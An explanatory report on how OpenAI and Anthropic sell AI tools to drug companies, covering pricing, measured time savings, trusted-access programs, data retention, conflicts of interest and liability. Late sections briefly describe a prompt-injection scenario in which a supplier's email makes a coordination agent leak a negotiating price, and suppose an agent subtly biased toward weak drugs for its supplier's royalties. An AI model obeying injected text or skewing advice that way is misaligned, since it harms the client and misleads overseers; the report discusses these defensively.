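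2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 40

The sample matches this result, but it also includes an expected dropout rate of 15%. Only about 34 patients per group would then finish, and the chance of detecting the difference would fall to roughly 73%. To have 40 finish, the company would have to enroll about 48 per group, or 144 in total. The sample is an illustration on a marketing page, and some methods of analysis can recover part of the lost information. But a real company that missed the problem could run a two-year trial that was too small, and lose far more time than it had saved on the draft.

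### Program coordination

No drug company seems to have said publicly that it uses Orchestra, although some may use it without saying so. The agreements in the table all came before OpenAI bought Orchestra in October, so their announcements can't be evidence that Moderna or Novo received it.

Drug companies may already use AI office tools for some coordination. Anthropic advertises a version of Claude for Microsoft 365 that works in Word, Excel and Outlook, so a program manager could ask it to compare a contractor's email with a timeline and draft a reply. That would help the manager but wouldn't give the whole company a shared plan.

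Sean Connolly of Evinova, a clinical trial technology company that AstraZeneca set up, predicts that trials in 2030 will be "managed by intelligent agents". He was describing a goal, but Claude may have a part in it because Evinova works with Anthropic.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it manages a drug program for a client. A contract to do so would presumably make the lab responsible for keeping the plan, let it book studies or change dates within limits, and specify the consequences if the program ran late. Novo's two announcements include no such terms, and in both the company promises human oversight.

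The labs supply more than software. OpenAI trains Novo's staff, and Anthropic is to help solve problems that Novo's scientists select. This resembles consulting, and the labs' engineers could learn a lot about how a drug program runs while doing it. Novo also decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic has gone further only with its own programs, including the muscular dystrophy treatment it acquired with Mithril.

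### Buying from both labs

Novo described the Anthropic agreement as an addition to its work with "other technology partners", so it does not seem to be replacing OpenAI. Novo also has a research agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia. Sanofi uses Claude in Concierge, and The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* lists it among the companies that had earlier agreements with OpenAI.

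A customer with two suppliers can compare them by giving both the same task. GSK recently tested a single supplier, Chai Discovery, a startup that licenses AI models for designing antibodies. GSK chose the targets, Chai supplied only the designs, and GSK made and tested them in its own laboratory, according to the Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) article *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026). GSK's scientists had doubted Chai's published results, but they found working designs for every target, and GSK signed an agreement about a year after the companies first met.

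Novo could test GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science in the same way. It could give both tools the data from 20 finished projects, remove the tools' names from the answers and ask its scientists which answers they would have acted on. Because Novo already knows how those projects turned out, it could also check which tool would have warned it about the failures. The projects would have to be unpublished, or the models might have learned the results in training.

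Such comparisons give Novo bargaining power. If one lab raises its prices or falls behind, Novo can move some work to the other within weeks, at least for tasks like searching papers or analyzing a dataset, where each request is mostly independent of the others. Work on regulated documents takes longer to move because Novo has to show that the new tool works reliably in its process. Using two suppliers also means two security reviews and two sets of tools for employees to learn.

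Coordination software would be harder to replace. After two years, a system like Orchestra's would hold the program's tasks, dependencies, past delays and the reasons for each change of plan. A company could export the tasks to another system, but it might lose much of the history, and a missing dependency could disrupt a program already underway. OpenAI therefore has a business reason to want Orchestra that is largely separate from the time the software saves. A customer that could switch research models within weeks might stay with OpenAI for years if OpenAI also held its program plan.

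Customers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the plan in a standard format and insisting that the software work with other companies' models. Novo could then use Claude for the science and Orchestra for the schedule, if OpenAI allowed it.

### Subscriptions, usage and licenses

The simplest way for an AI lab to charge is a subscription for each employee. This makes the bill predictable and suits office work, where many people each use the tool a little. Anthropic sells Claude this way to small teams and negotiates with larger organizations.

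For heavier work, the labs charge by usage, usually by the token. The lab earns the same whether or not the analysis leads to a drug, and it earns more if the model writes longer answers, so the customer has to watch for waste.

A license lets a customer use a model for a set period or purpose, sometimes in a version adapted to the customer's data. Chai licenses its models and has no drugs of its own, yet it signed six large drug companies in nine months, and investors valued it at $3.8 billion in July 2026. OpenAI is one of those investors, so it already has an indirect stake in licensing drug-design models.

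### A share of the drug

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised a fourth possibility in January 2026. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website dated January 18, wrote that as AI moved into fields like drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" would share in the value created. (IP is intellectual property, such as patents.)

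She was more specific in the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), released a day later. She said that if OpenAI licensed its technology to a drug company and the resulting drug sold well, OpenAI could receive a share of all the drug's sales. She presented this as a longer-term idea that would align OpenAI's interests with the customer's. That month she also told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered". The Information reported this under a headline saying that OpenAI planned to take a cut of its customers' discoveries, a firmer claim than she made on the podcast.

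Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on February 3 that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs, or invest in the company, in return for a royalty on sales. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). None seems to have become public since. When The Daily Upside asked Novo and OpenAI whether their April agreement included a share of sales, neither responded.

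In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) compared OpenAI's offer to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for royalties on his next book. He argued that trials, not discovery, hold medicine back, and that AI-designed drugs are no more likely than others to win approval. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*, likewise doubted that customers like outcome-based pricing as much as suppliers do.

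A rough calculation supports them. Suppose OpenAI would receive 1% of the sales of a drug about to enter trials, and that the drug, if regulators approve it, would reach the market in eight years and sell $1 billion a year for ten years. The royalties would total $100 million. With the 9.6% likelihood of approval from the industry analysis, the expected amount is $9.6 million. Because most of it would arrive more than a decade from now, it is worth about $2.8 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year.

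The $2.8 million is small compared with the cost of developing a drug but very large compared with the cost of using a model. GPT-Rosalind's output costs about $0.86 for a task like those in OpenAI's tests, so that sum would pay for more than three million tasks. Almost any drug company would be better off paying by usage, unless it expected the drug to fail.

A royalty makes more sense if the AI company contributes more than the use of a model. In March 2026, Eli Lilly agreed to pay the AI drug developer Insilico Medicine $115 million upfront and up to $2.75 billion in total, plus royalties, for exclusive worldwide rights to potential medicines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). Only about 4% of that total is upfront, so Insilico shares much of the risk. OpenAI could ask for similar terms if it supplied a promising candidate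 or helped pay for the trials, and Altman suggested that OpenAI might act as an investor.

Such contracts would be hard to write with customers like Novo. If GPT-Rosalind found the evidence for a target, Claude Science analyzed the experiments and Novo's chemists made the molecule, both AI labs could claim part of the credit. Novo would have to record what each tool contributed, or refuse to pay royalties to either lab.

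For coordination software, OpenAI could instead charge for time saved, for example $200,000 for each month that a company filed ahead of its original plan. The customer would pay only if it filed early. But OpenAI would earn more if the plan allowed too much time, and the customer would pay less if it allowed too little, so they would need an independent estimate of how long the program would have taken without the software.

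## What has been measured, and how much time it can save

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much time AI has saved over a whole drug program. The available measurements cover single tasks. The largest set comes from Anthropic's post of October 27, 2026, which reported on several months of work with six organizations that develop or finance medicines and also disclosed the Mithril purchase.

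According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic wanted to learn where its models do well and badly in drug development, and to help create new medicines. It said the work had shown which model improvements should come first, but did not name them. Most of the projects are preclinical. The figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who may have chosen to report the tasks that went best.

| Partner | Task | Reported result | Compared with |
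|---|---|---|---|
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing records | All 11 problems that people found and 7 more; under 3 hours | Four reviewers, almost 26 hours |
| Enveda | Drafting a regulatory document | 4 hours | About 3 months by hand |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Assessing plans for early trials | A first analysis from one prompt | Several days of staff work |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving two antibody fragments | About 1,010 variants in 10 weeks; binding more than 10 times stronger | The original molecules |
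| Divergence Labs | Designing an antibody for food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month; 23 promising parts | A standard drug, for one of two functions |
| Generate Biomedicines | Shortening a cell therapy's genetic instructions | About 70% shorter; about 10 times as many receptors | The standard version |
| The Column Group | Judging which targets are worth pursuing | Tested on 45 pairs of target and disease | No comparison reported |

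Only Enveda and Bristol Myers Squibb compared how long Claude took with how long their staff would need. BigHat and Generate mainly compared new molecules or designs with old ones, which may matter more to patients but provides little evidence about the schedule.

### Enveda's manufacturing records

Enveda searches plants and microbes for medicines and has three candidates in human testing, as Wu reported in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding* (2026). For every batch of a drug, the manufacturer records the ingredients, the steps, the measurements and who signed for them. The developer has to check these records before it gives the drug to patients. Enveda's manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on such documents.

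Enveda worked with Anthropic to build a checker that compares manufacturing documents and flags possible problems. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) describes a test of the checker on 1,061 pages from a Phase 2 manufacturing campaign. Four of Enveda's reviewers and some outside consultants read the same pages. A member of the quality team then judged the findings against what an auditor would be expected to raise.

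The people found 11 problems that needed action. The software identified all 11 across several runs, but it is unclear whether each run found all of them or only the runs combined did. In one timed run, it also flagged seven problems that the people had missed. Enveda considered all seven relevant and resolved them with the manufacturer.

That run took just under 3 hours, compared with almost 26 hours for the four reviewers. Udinmwen put this 89% cut in review time in a headline. The 3 hours include the time people spent judging the flags, including any false alarms. The software also misread a handwritten note, but marked it for someone to verify.

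The seven extra problems are probably more important than the speed. The people and the software found 18 problems in total, and the people caught 61% of them. Dan Wee, an Enveda executive, told a conference in November that the software had made "seven major findings". The written evaluation calls these seven relevant, and auditors often grade problems as critical, major or minor, so "major" may be stronger than the evaluation supports.

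The 11-out-of-11 result is also imprecise, because a checker that missed about one problem in four would still catch all 11 about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Nobody knows how many problems both the people and the software missed. The true total could be well above 18 if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, for example because the evidence is spread across several documents.

The test used one set of records. Other factories use different forms, and some rely more on handwriting, so the error rate could be very different there. A stronger test would plant known errors in records from several factories and hide from the judge whether a person or the software had reported each one. Enveda has published an example of the checker, so other companies could run such a test.

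The effect on Enveda's schedule was probably small. If the 26 hours are the combined time of four people working in parallel, each spent less than a day on the records, and the software brought the result forward by a few hours. If they worked one after another, it saved about three working days. Enveda saved 23 hours of skilled work in either case, but saving 23 hours of work does not necessarily make a program finish 23 hours earlier.

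Catching the extra problems could have saved more time than the faster review. As an invented example, suppose there was a 5% chance that one of the seven would have delayed a trial by four months. Catching them early would save an average of 0.2 months, or about six days. A company might reasonably buy the checker for this reason even if it worked no faster than the human reviewers.

Less paperwork could also free up chemists' time. A chemist who spends 75% of the week on documents has 25% left for chemistry. Halving the paperwork would raise that to 62.5%, two and a half times as much. Most chemists would gain less, since 75% was the highest share at Enveda. The extra time would also help only if the company had useful chemistry for them to do.

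### Drafting regulatory documents

Claude also wrote first drafts of two important regulatory documents for Enveda. It finished one in 4 hours, while people usually need about 3 months. Enveda's ordinary review found one minor error in the other.

This seems to be the error that Health Data Management describes, a mistaken unit conversion in an investigator's brochure. The brochure summarizes for trial doctors what the company knows about a drug, including its doses and its effects in animals. Enveda's reviewers corrected the error before the company sent the brochure to the FDA. A unit error can be trivial or serious depending on where it occurs. Mistaking micrograms for milligrams changes a dose by a factor of a thousand, so a low error count alone doesn't show that a draft is safe to use.

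The 4 hours and the 3 months probably measure different things. The 4 hours covers only a first draft, while much of the 3 months may be spent waiting for data from other departments, collecting comments and getting approval. If reviewers need another two weeks to check Claude's draft, the saving is still about two and a half months. But if the document needs a laboratory result that arrives in week 10, Claude can't finish it before then.

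Novo Nordisk reports an even larger reduction for clinical study reports, the long documents that set out how a trial was run and what it found. In a case study for Anthropic, the company says Claude cut the time for a report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The ten minutes must be only the time to generate the text, because nobody could read the report in that time, let alone check it. Statisticians also have to finish their analysis before Claude starts.

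If checking took two weeks, Novo would have its report about eight weeks earlier. That would be useful after the last trial, when the company may need the report before it can apply for approval. After an earlier trial, the company may already be using the main results to prepare the next one, so waiting for the full report might not delay anything.

A fair comparison for either company would measure the time from when the last data arrive to when the responsible person signs the document. It would also count corrections the regulator later requests, since a fast draft that leads to an extra round of questions could lose more time than it saved.

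### Trial planning at Bristol Myers Squibb

Bristol Myers Squibb, the large American drug company, was the last of the six partners to join. It uses Claude to assess trial plans for drugs in early clinical trials and to estimate how likely those trials are to succeed. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development there, said that a single prompt produced a solid first analysis that would normally take days. The two companies plan to expand the work in 2027.

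Saving a few days matters little in a two-year trial, but a better plan could save much more time, because a trial with the wrong dose or too few patients may have to be repeated. The value of the work therefore depends mostly on whether Claude's advice is good, which the companies have not published any measurements of.

One forecast can't settle the question. If Claude gives a drug a 30% chance and the drug fails, that is the likeliest outcome whether or not Claude understood the drug. Forecasters usually look at many predictions and average the squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing about the drugs and gave every Phase 2 trial a 30.7% chance, the industry's average success rate between 2006 and 2015, would score about 0.21:

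0.307 × (1 − 0.307)² + 0.693 × (0 − 0.307)² ≈ 0.21

Claude would have to score clearly below this over dozens of trials before Bristol Myers Squibb could trust its forecasts. Waiting for new results would take years, so the company would do better to run the test on its own finished but unpublished trials.

The company also has a broader target of cutting development cycle times by 30% with AI. Its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said at the launch of Claude Science that it is well on its way to exceeding that target, MedCity News reported. The company already uses AI to screen all its small-molecule candidates, and many of its larger ones, before they reach a wet lab. A 30% cut could save more than three and a half years of a 12-year program, or about 16 months if it applied only to the four and a half years that the cancer review gives for discovery. Boerner didn't make clear which stages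 the target covers, so it is hard to compare with other companies' results.

### The discovery projects

BigHat Biosciences already combined AI with an automated laboratory when it began working with Anthropic. It wanted to improve two antibody fragments, one that finds cancer cells and one that keeps the drug in the body for longer. Claude connected to BigHat's system for experimental data and proposed changes, and the laboratory made and tested about 100 variants a week. The best version bound more than ten times as strongly as the original. The cancer-targeting fragment became stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and the other fragment clumped at less than a hundredth of its original rate.

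Midway through the project, the team began to suspect that its standard measure of stability was misleading. Claude and the researchers re-examined the raw data and proposed a different measure and a change to the experiment. This may have been Claude's most useful contribution, since the laboratory could otherwise have spent weeks improving the wrong measure. BigHat did not report a parallel project that used only its earlier methods, so it is hard to say how much of the overall result was due to Claude.

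Divergence Labs is developing a food allergy drug that is meant to pull IgE, the antibody that sets off allergic reactions, away from immune cells, as well as catch IgE in the blood. The drug needs one part that binds IgE and another that detaches it from the cell. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month with little human help. Early tests found three parts that bind IgE and 20 that detach it, and three of those 20 seemed to remove more IgE than a standard drug.

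Dividing 23 by 35,000 would give a success rate of less than 0.1%, but that figure is meaningful only if the laboratory tested every design, and companies usually test only a small share. Divergence now has to combine the two functions in one antibody, and parts that work well separately can interfere with each other.

Generate Biomedicines wants to extend CAR-T therapy, which uses immune cells engineered to attack cancer, from blood cancers to solid tumors. Six of its scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to shorten part of the genetic instructions that the cells carry. That leaves room to add instructions suited to other cancers. In laboratory tests, the cells made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognize cancer, killed tumor cells more efficiently and stayed active longer. More receptors are not always better in patients, though, because very sensitive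 cells may attack healthy tissue that carries small amounts of the same target.

The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades, where a small team would use Claude to run many drug programs at once. This is the project closest to program management, but Pleiades's first tool is for assessing whether a target is worth pursuing. Pleiades tested it on 45 target-disease pairs. Neither 龙 nor 日本時事新聞 reports how often the tool was right. With so few pairs, even a score of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. A reliable tool of this kind would be very valuable because drugs fail most often for lack of efficacy.

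### From a faster task to a faster program

A simple formula shows how much a faster task can shorten a program. Let T be the program's original length, p the share of its critical path that the task takes up, and s the factor by which the task becomes faster. The new length is

T' = T(1 − p + p/s)

The unchanged part of the program takes T(1 − p), and the faster task takes Tp/s. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a computation runs when only part of it is sped up.

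Take a program of 144 months, or 12 years, with a document on the critical path that takes three months to write. Then p is 3 ÷ 144, or about 2.1%. If the writing took no time at all, p/s would be zero and the program would take

144 × (1 − 0.021) ≈ 141 months

If a document that takes three months is written in a tenth of the time, a 144-month program shortens to 141.3 months, a saving of about 2%. Three months is roughly 500 working hours, so writing the document in 4 hours would be a speedup of about 125 times, but it would shorten the program by only about eight more days.

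If the task has slack, it is not on the critical path, so p is zero and the program still takes 144 months however fast the task becomes.

| Change in a 144-month program | Time on the critical path | New length | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster record check, if reviewers worked one after another | From 26 hours to 3 | 143.9 months | 0.1% |
| Instant drafting, task has slack | None | 144 months | 0% |
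| Instant drafting, task on the critical path | From 3 months to 0 | 141 months | 2.1% |
| A quarter less time between trials | From 20 months to 15 | 139 months | 3.5% |
| All waiting for information and operations six times faster | From 57.6 months to 9.6 | 96 months | 33% |

The 20 months between trials come from the IQVIA Institute, which estimated the gap at 17 months in 2024 and three months longer in 2025. The last row uses a breakdown of development time by Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, who attributes 40% of it to information and operations.

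Small savings can add up. A program needs a trial application, protocols, study reports and an application for approval, and several of these may fall on the critical path. Saving three months at four such points would shorten the program by a year, or 8%, which would be worth a great deal to a company with a successful drug.

The formula can also overstate the time saved, because shortening one task can change which tasks are on the critical path. Suppose the company can now write the three-month document in a day, but stability tests that run alongside the writing take two months. The program finishes only one month earlier, because it still has to wait for the tests. To save the other two months, the company would have to speed up the tests as well.

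No Orchestra customer seems to have published a measured result. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it said one goal was to get treatments to patients sooner. Orchestra's software is meant to shorten the time between tasks, which Enveda's checker and Novo's report writer mostly don't affect. In the table, a modest improvement there saves more time than instantly writing a document that normally takes three months. But the table's figure of a quarter is an assumption, and companies use some of the time between tasks to analyze data or raise money, which better scheduling would not eliminate.

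### More ideas than anyone can test

Speeding up an early task can also create a queue at a later one. For example, researchers may come up with ideas faster than they can test them. This seems especially likely in drug discovery, because experiments with cells and animals are slow.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten molecules a week and its chemists propose eight. If AI doubles the proposals to 16, the laboratory tests ten a week instead of eight, a gain of only 25%. The other six go untested each week, leaving a backlog of 60 after ten weeks. The laboratory benefits further only if AI also helps it choose the best ten to test. Divergence's 35,000 designs in a month are an extreme case, since no ordinary laboratory could make them all.

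BigHat's automated laboratory and Anthropic's own wet lab are partly a response to this. They add testing capacity next to the model that produces the ideas. Nothing similar exists for the later stages, where the equivalent would be more patients willing to join a trial.

### Twelve years to seven or eight

The most optimistic forecast came from Narasimhan, who said at Anthropic's Claude Science launch that AI could cut drug development from about 12 years to seven or eight, and might double the industry's success rate from around 8% to 16%. He sits on Anthropic's board, as MedCity News notes, but he also runs one of the world's largest drug companies and knows what takes up its time.

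On his own figures, the shorter timeline would mean removing most or all of the time lost to information and operational delays. His description of what AI can do leads to a somewhat longer estimate. He expects AI to bring the wait for information "down almost to zero" but only to reduce operational delays significantly, and he thinks the industry is stuck with the 60% of the time that experiments take. If information and operations each account for 20% of the time (he did not give the split), and AI removes the first entirely and halves the second, development takes

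12 × (0.60 + 0 + 0.10) = 8.4 years

This also assumes that all of the waiting delays approval. Some of it must overlap with experiments, because staff look for information and negotiate contracts while an animal study is running, and removing that part would not speed up approval. The published results from Enveda and Novo are consistent with large savings in some information and paperwork tasks. They provide almost no evidence on the operational half, which includes organizing trials and getting a big company to act.

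The doubled success rate could be worth more than the saved years. At 8%, companies have to take about 12 or 13 drugs into trials for each approval, and at 16% they need about six. But to double the overall rate, the success rate in each of the three trial phases would have to rise by about 26%, assuming the approval rate at regulatory review stayed the same. For Phase 2, that means a rise from 30.7% to almost 39%. In Roland's small group of programs that used AI, Phase 2 success was no better than usual.

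Narasimhan said that AI has largely not solved how to tell whether a target is the right one. The second half of his forecast therefore depends on either progress on that problem or large gains elsewhere, such as safer molecules, better doses and better patient selection. Boerner was more careful at the same event. "We don't want to get over our skis," he said, citing talk of curing cancer in our lifetime as an example of what the industry should avoid.

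Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, thinks AI can't shorten the trials themselves. He told Tech Brew (2025) that it was too early to judge AI's effect on drug development, because the first AI-designed drugs were only then entering early trials. This is more cautious than Narasimhan's forecast, but the two men agree that biology limits how short a trial can be. If a drug takes a year to slow a disease, a trial has to follow patients for a year. They could disagree only about how much time AI can save before and after the trial.

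How much time AI can save depends on which stages count as part of the trial. Suppose a company needs 6 months to set up a trial, 18 to enroll the patients, 12 to follow the last of them and 4 to analyze the results, a total of 40 months. Software can't shorten the 12 months of follow-up. If AI halved the other three stages, the trial would take 26 months, about a third less, but each patient's treatment would last as long as before.

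Anthropic seems to see an opportunity there. ICON, a contract research organization, is to give Claude to 40,200 employees who run clinical trials, according to *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic says enrollment, not science, delays up to 80% of trials. That is the share of trials delayed, not the share of time lost, so it can't be used as p in the formula. A trial that enrolls its last patient a week late counts the same as one that takes an extra year.

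ICON could provide much better evidence than a test on one set of documents. It runs many similar trials, so it could introduce Claude in a random selection of them first and compare how long each trial took from when its plan was approved to when the last patient enrolled. For common diseases, a tool that searches medical records might find eligible patients much faster. But software can't increase the number of patients who have a rare disease, and for the muscular dystrophy in Anthropic's own program, there may be only a few hundred to find.

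## Who gets access, who controls the data and who answers for errors

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which drug companies may use their strongest biology models. A company that gets access then decides how much of its program to show the AI lab, and it usually stays responsible for the model's mistakes.

### Why the labs restrict biology models

The skills that help scientists develop a medicine could also help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A malicious user can exploit this overlap by disguising a dangerous request as ordinary research.

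Anthropic concluded that its Claude Fable 5 model could give such a user substantial help unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programs. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train models. Unlike trusted access, which limits who can use a model, these controls would limit what it learns.

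The restrictions cover some of the abilities that drug companies want most. Molecular design is one of the subjects on which Anthropic restricts its strongest models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half the proteins that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to them, a larger share than in the company's August experiment.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI judges applicants for GPT-Rosalind on beneficial use, governance and safety oversight, and controlled access. According to *Request access*, OpenAI's application page from the preview period, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also limit the model to people with an approved need for it and protect their accounts. The person applying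 must show government identification.

A large drug company probably meets most of these conditions already. A one-person company like Mithril would struggle with the second, because nobody else works there to oversee the founder. The rules may therefore favor large companies, even though a small one might gain more from the model.

Approved organizations enter one of two tiers, according to OpenAI. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind. Moving up from Discovery requires another review. The two names on OpenAI's October price list correspond to these tiers, so gpt-rosalind-discovery is the more restricted version, not a model specialized for drug discovery.

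OpenAI describes only in general terms which restrictions it relaxes for approved users. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which covers an earlier arrangement, says these users can get more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and watches for abuse.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate program for its general models. Its approved uses include regulatory and quality work, so it may suit program staff better than GPT-Rosalind does. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion without a refund, so a company that uses one of these models to prepare a filing would need another way to finish it.

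### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions with different safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but small AI systems called classifiers detect risky biology requests and send them to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus by about 85%, mainly by letting Fable answer questions about health and education. Requests about toxicology, virology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional drug development.

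The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals the other version, Claude Mythos, as well as Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The looser rules cover professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's announcements don't include a checklist like OpenAI's. When Anthropic vetted exempted users by hand in 2025, it checked whether the organization was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. The new program probably has similar criteria.

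Anthropic developed the program with the US government, and in September only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Novo Nordisk, a Danish company, signed its Claude Science agreement that month. Life scientists can now apply for the newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Access may still depend on politics, since US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily (HLTH, 2026). A drug program lasts more than a decade, so a company should be able to continue it without any particular model.

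### What a coordination system has to see

A research model can do useful work with a few datasets. A coordination system needs less biology but access to more of the company's information. It needs unpublished results, because a bad safety study changes the plan, and the schedules of every department and supplier. It also needs contracts, which show what the company would pay to cancel a study or move its date.

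A competitor who saw these records together would know which drug is in trouble, when the company expects to file and how much it pays its manufacturer. A delayed filing can also move a listed company's share price, so people who see the plan may have inside information.

Even people working on the program should not see everything. The manufacturer needs to know when the animal facility expects the batch, but not what a rival manufacturer offered. In a blinded trial, the staff running it must not know which patients received the drug. An agent that could combine shipping records with patient data might work out who did and mention it in a progress report. The safest protection is keeping the agent from reading records that its user isn't allowed to see.

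Contractors' emails also create a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in text it will read. A supplier could hide an instruction to reveal the highest price the company will pay, and the agent might include that price in its reply. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most resistant model yet on an outside test of such attacks, but a resistant model can still fail. A company could reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve every message the agent sends to outsiders.

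### Training, retention and separation between clients

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on business customers' data | Not by default | Prohibited in its 2025 commercial terms |
| Retention | Depends on the product and contract; approval for GPT-Rosalind does not switch on zero data retention | 30 days by default for Mythos models |
| Data the customer can store itself | Large research datasets | Claude Science datasets; prompts and answers under a new system |
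| Limits on sharing access | Approved staff only, with no outside users | Vetted users only for Mythos |

Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will instead store them in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated checks will run there, and the customer's staff will do any human review by default. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers use Mythos 5.2 without the 30-day retention, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

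According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026), Claude Science datasets stay on a laboratory's own systems. This keeps most of the raw data from Anthropic. However, Claude runs on outside servers, so any passage it reads must leave the laboratory. The same is true of files that a customer keeps in its own storage and lets GPT-Rosalind analyze.

An AI lab that promises not to train on its customers' data could still learn from that data in other ways. Suppose ten companies use the same manufacturer, and the lab's software shows that its deliveries are six weeks late on average. An eleventh customer would benefit from knowing this, and the average wouldn't reveal any one company's results. But the manufacturer would object, and the ten companies might consider the information theirs. A contract for coordination software should specify whether the lab may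 use such averages. No terms for the combined Orchestra and Rosalind product seem to be public.

OpenAI's limits on sharing GPT-Rosalind could also complicate that product. OpenAI bars approved customers from giving outsiders access to the model through an agent or service, but Orchestra's software is most useful when manufacturers and contract research organizations update the plan directly. OpenAI would have to approve each contractor, keep GPT-Rosalind out of the shared part of the software, or change the rule.

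### When the supplier also develops drugs

Anthropic sells Claude to drug companies while running its own drug programs. Customers may worry that Anthropic will compete with them, or that the information they give Claude will help Anthropic's scientists. Anthropic's executives say that working on rare and neglected diseases lets the company avoid competing directly with its customers.

This is a good answer for Novo's main business, since a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy takes no sales from an obesity drug. It is less reassuring for small companies, which often choose rare diseases because large companies ignore them. Modalis Therapeutics, for example, has been developing a gene-based treatment for LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, the disease Mithril's antibody is meant to treat.

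Anthropic's choice of disease also does little to protect customers' knowledge that is useful for many drugs. If a customer spent a year learning why its bispecific antibodies were hard to manufacture, Anthropic could use the explanation in its own program. Anthropic could also change its mind about which diseases to pursue. If its antibody helped with a common form of muscle wasting, patients and shareholders would want Anthropic to develop it for that disease too.

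The dispute over the enzyme discovery showed how hard such suspicions are to settle, so drug companies could ask for more than a denial. Anthropic could bar its drug developers from seeing customer data, log every employee who opens it and let an outside auditor inspect the log. Contract research organizations already work for competing drug companies and have to keep each client's secrets from the others, so drug companies are used to negotiating such terms.

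The conflict does not seem to have driven away large customers so far. Novo signed its research agreement 11 weeks after Anthropic announced its drug programs. eMarketer considers partnerships more likely than Anthropic becoming a drugmaker, because large drug companies have their own AI tools and decades of private research data. They would be more reluctant to share that data than anything else.

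### Would a share of drug sales create the same conflict?

OpenAI has discussed taking a share of the sales of drugs that customers develop with its models. This would give it a financial interest in particular drugs without making it a drug developer. Through Orchestra's software, it might also hold the schedules of competing customers. Suppose OpenAI received 3% of the sales of one customer's drug and nothing from another customer's rival drug. If the rival reached the market first and took $300 million a year of the first drug's sales, OpenAI would lose $9 million a year.

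A share of sales could also bias OpenAI's advice about when to stop developing a drug. Say a trial costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a drug that would earn $600 million. The drug company should abandon it, since the expected income is only $60 million. But OpenAI would pay none of the cost and could expect $1.8 million from its 3% share of sales, so it would gain if the trial went ahead. An agent that was slightly too optimistic about weak drugs would be very hard to detect.

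If OpenAI helped pay for a customer's trial, it would have more reason to want a bad trial stopped, but also more reason to favor that customer over a rival. Charging both customers by usage avoids most of this conflict of interest. Anthropic's conflict is stronger now because it already owns drug programs, while OpenAI has not announced any agreement for a share of sales.

### When an agent misses a safety signal

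US and European rules make a trial's sponsor, the company or person that takes responsibility for the trial, answerable for its safety reports. In the United States, a sponsor must promptly review all the safety information it receives about its drug. The seven-day deadline for reporting a suspected fatal or life-threatening reaction starts when the sponsor first receives the information. If a hospital emails about such a reaction, an AI agent files the message as a routine update and an employee finds it ten days later, the sponsor has missed the deadline and the agent's mistake does not excuse it.

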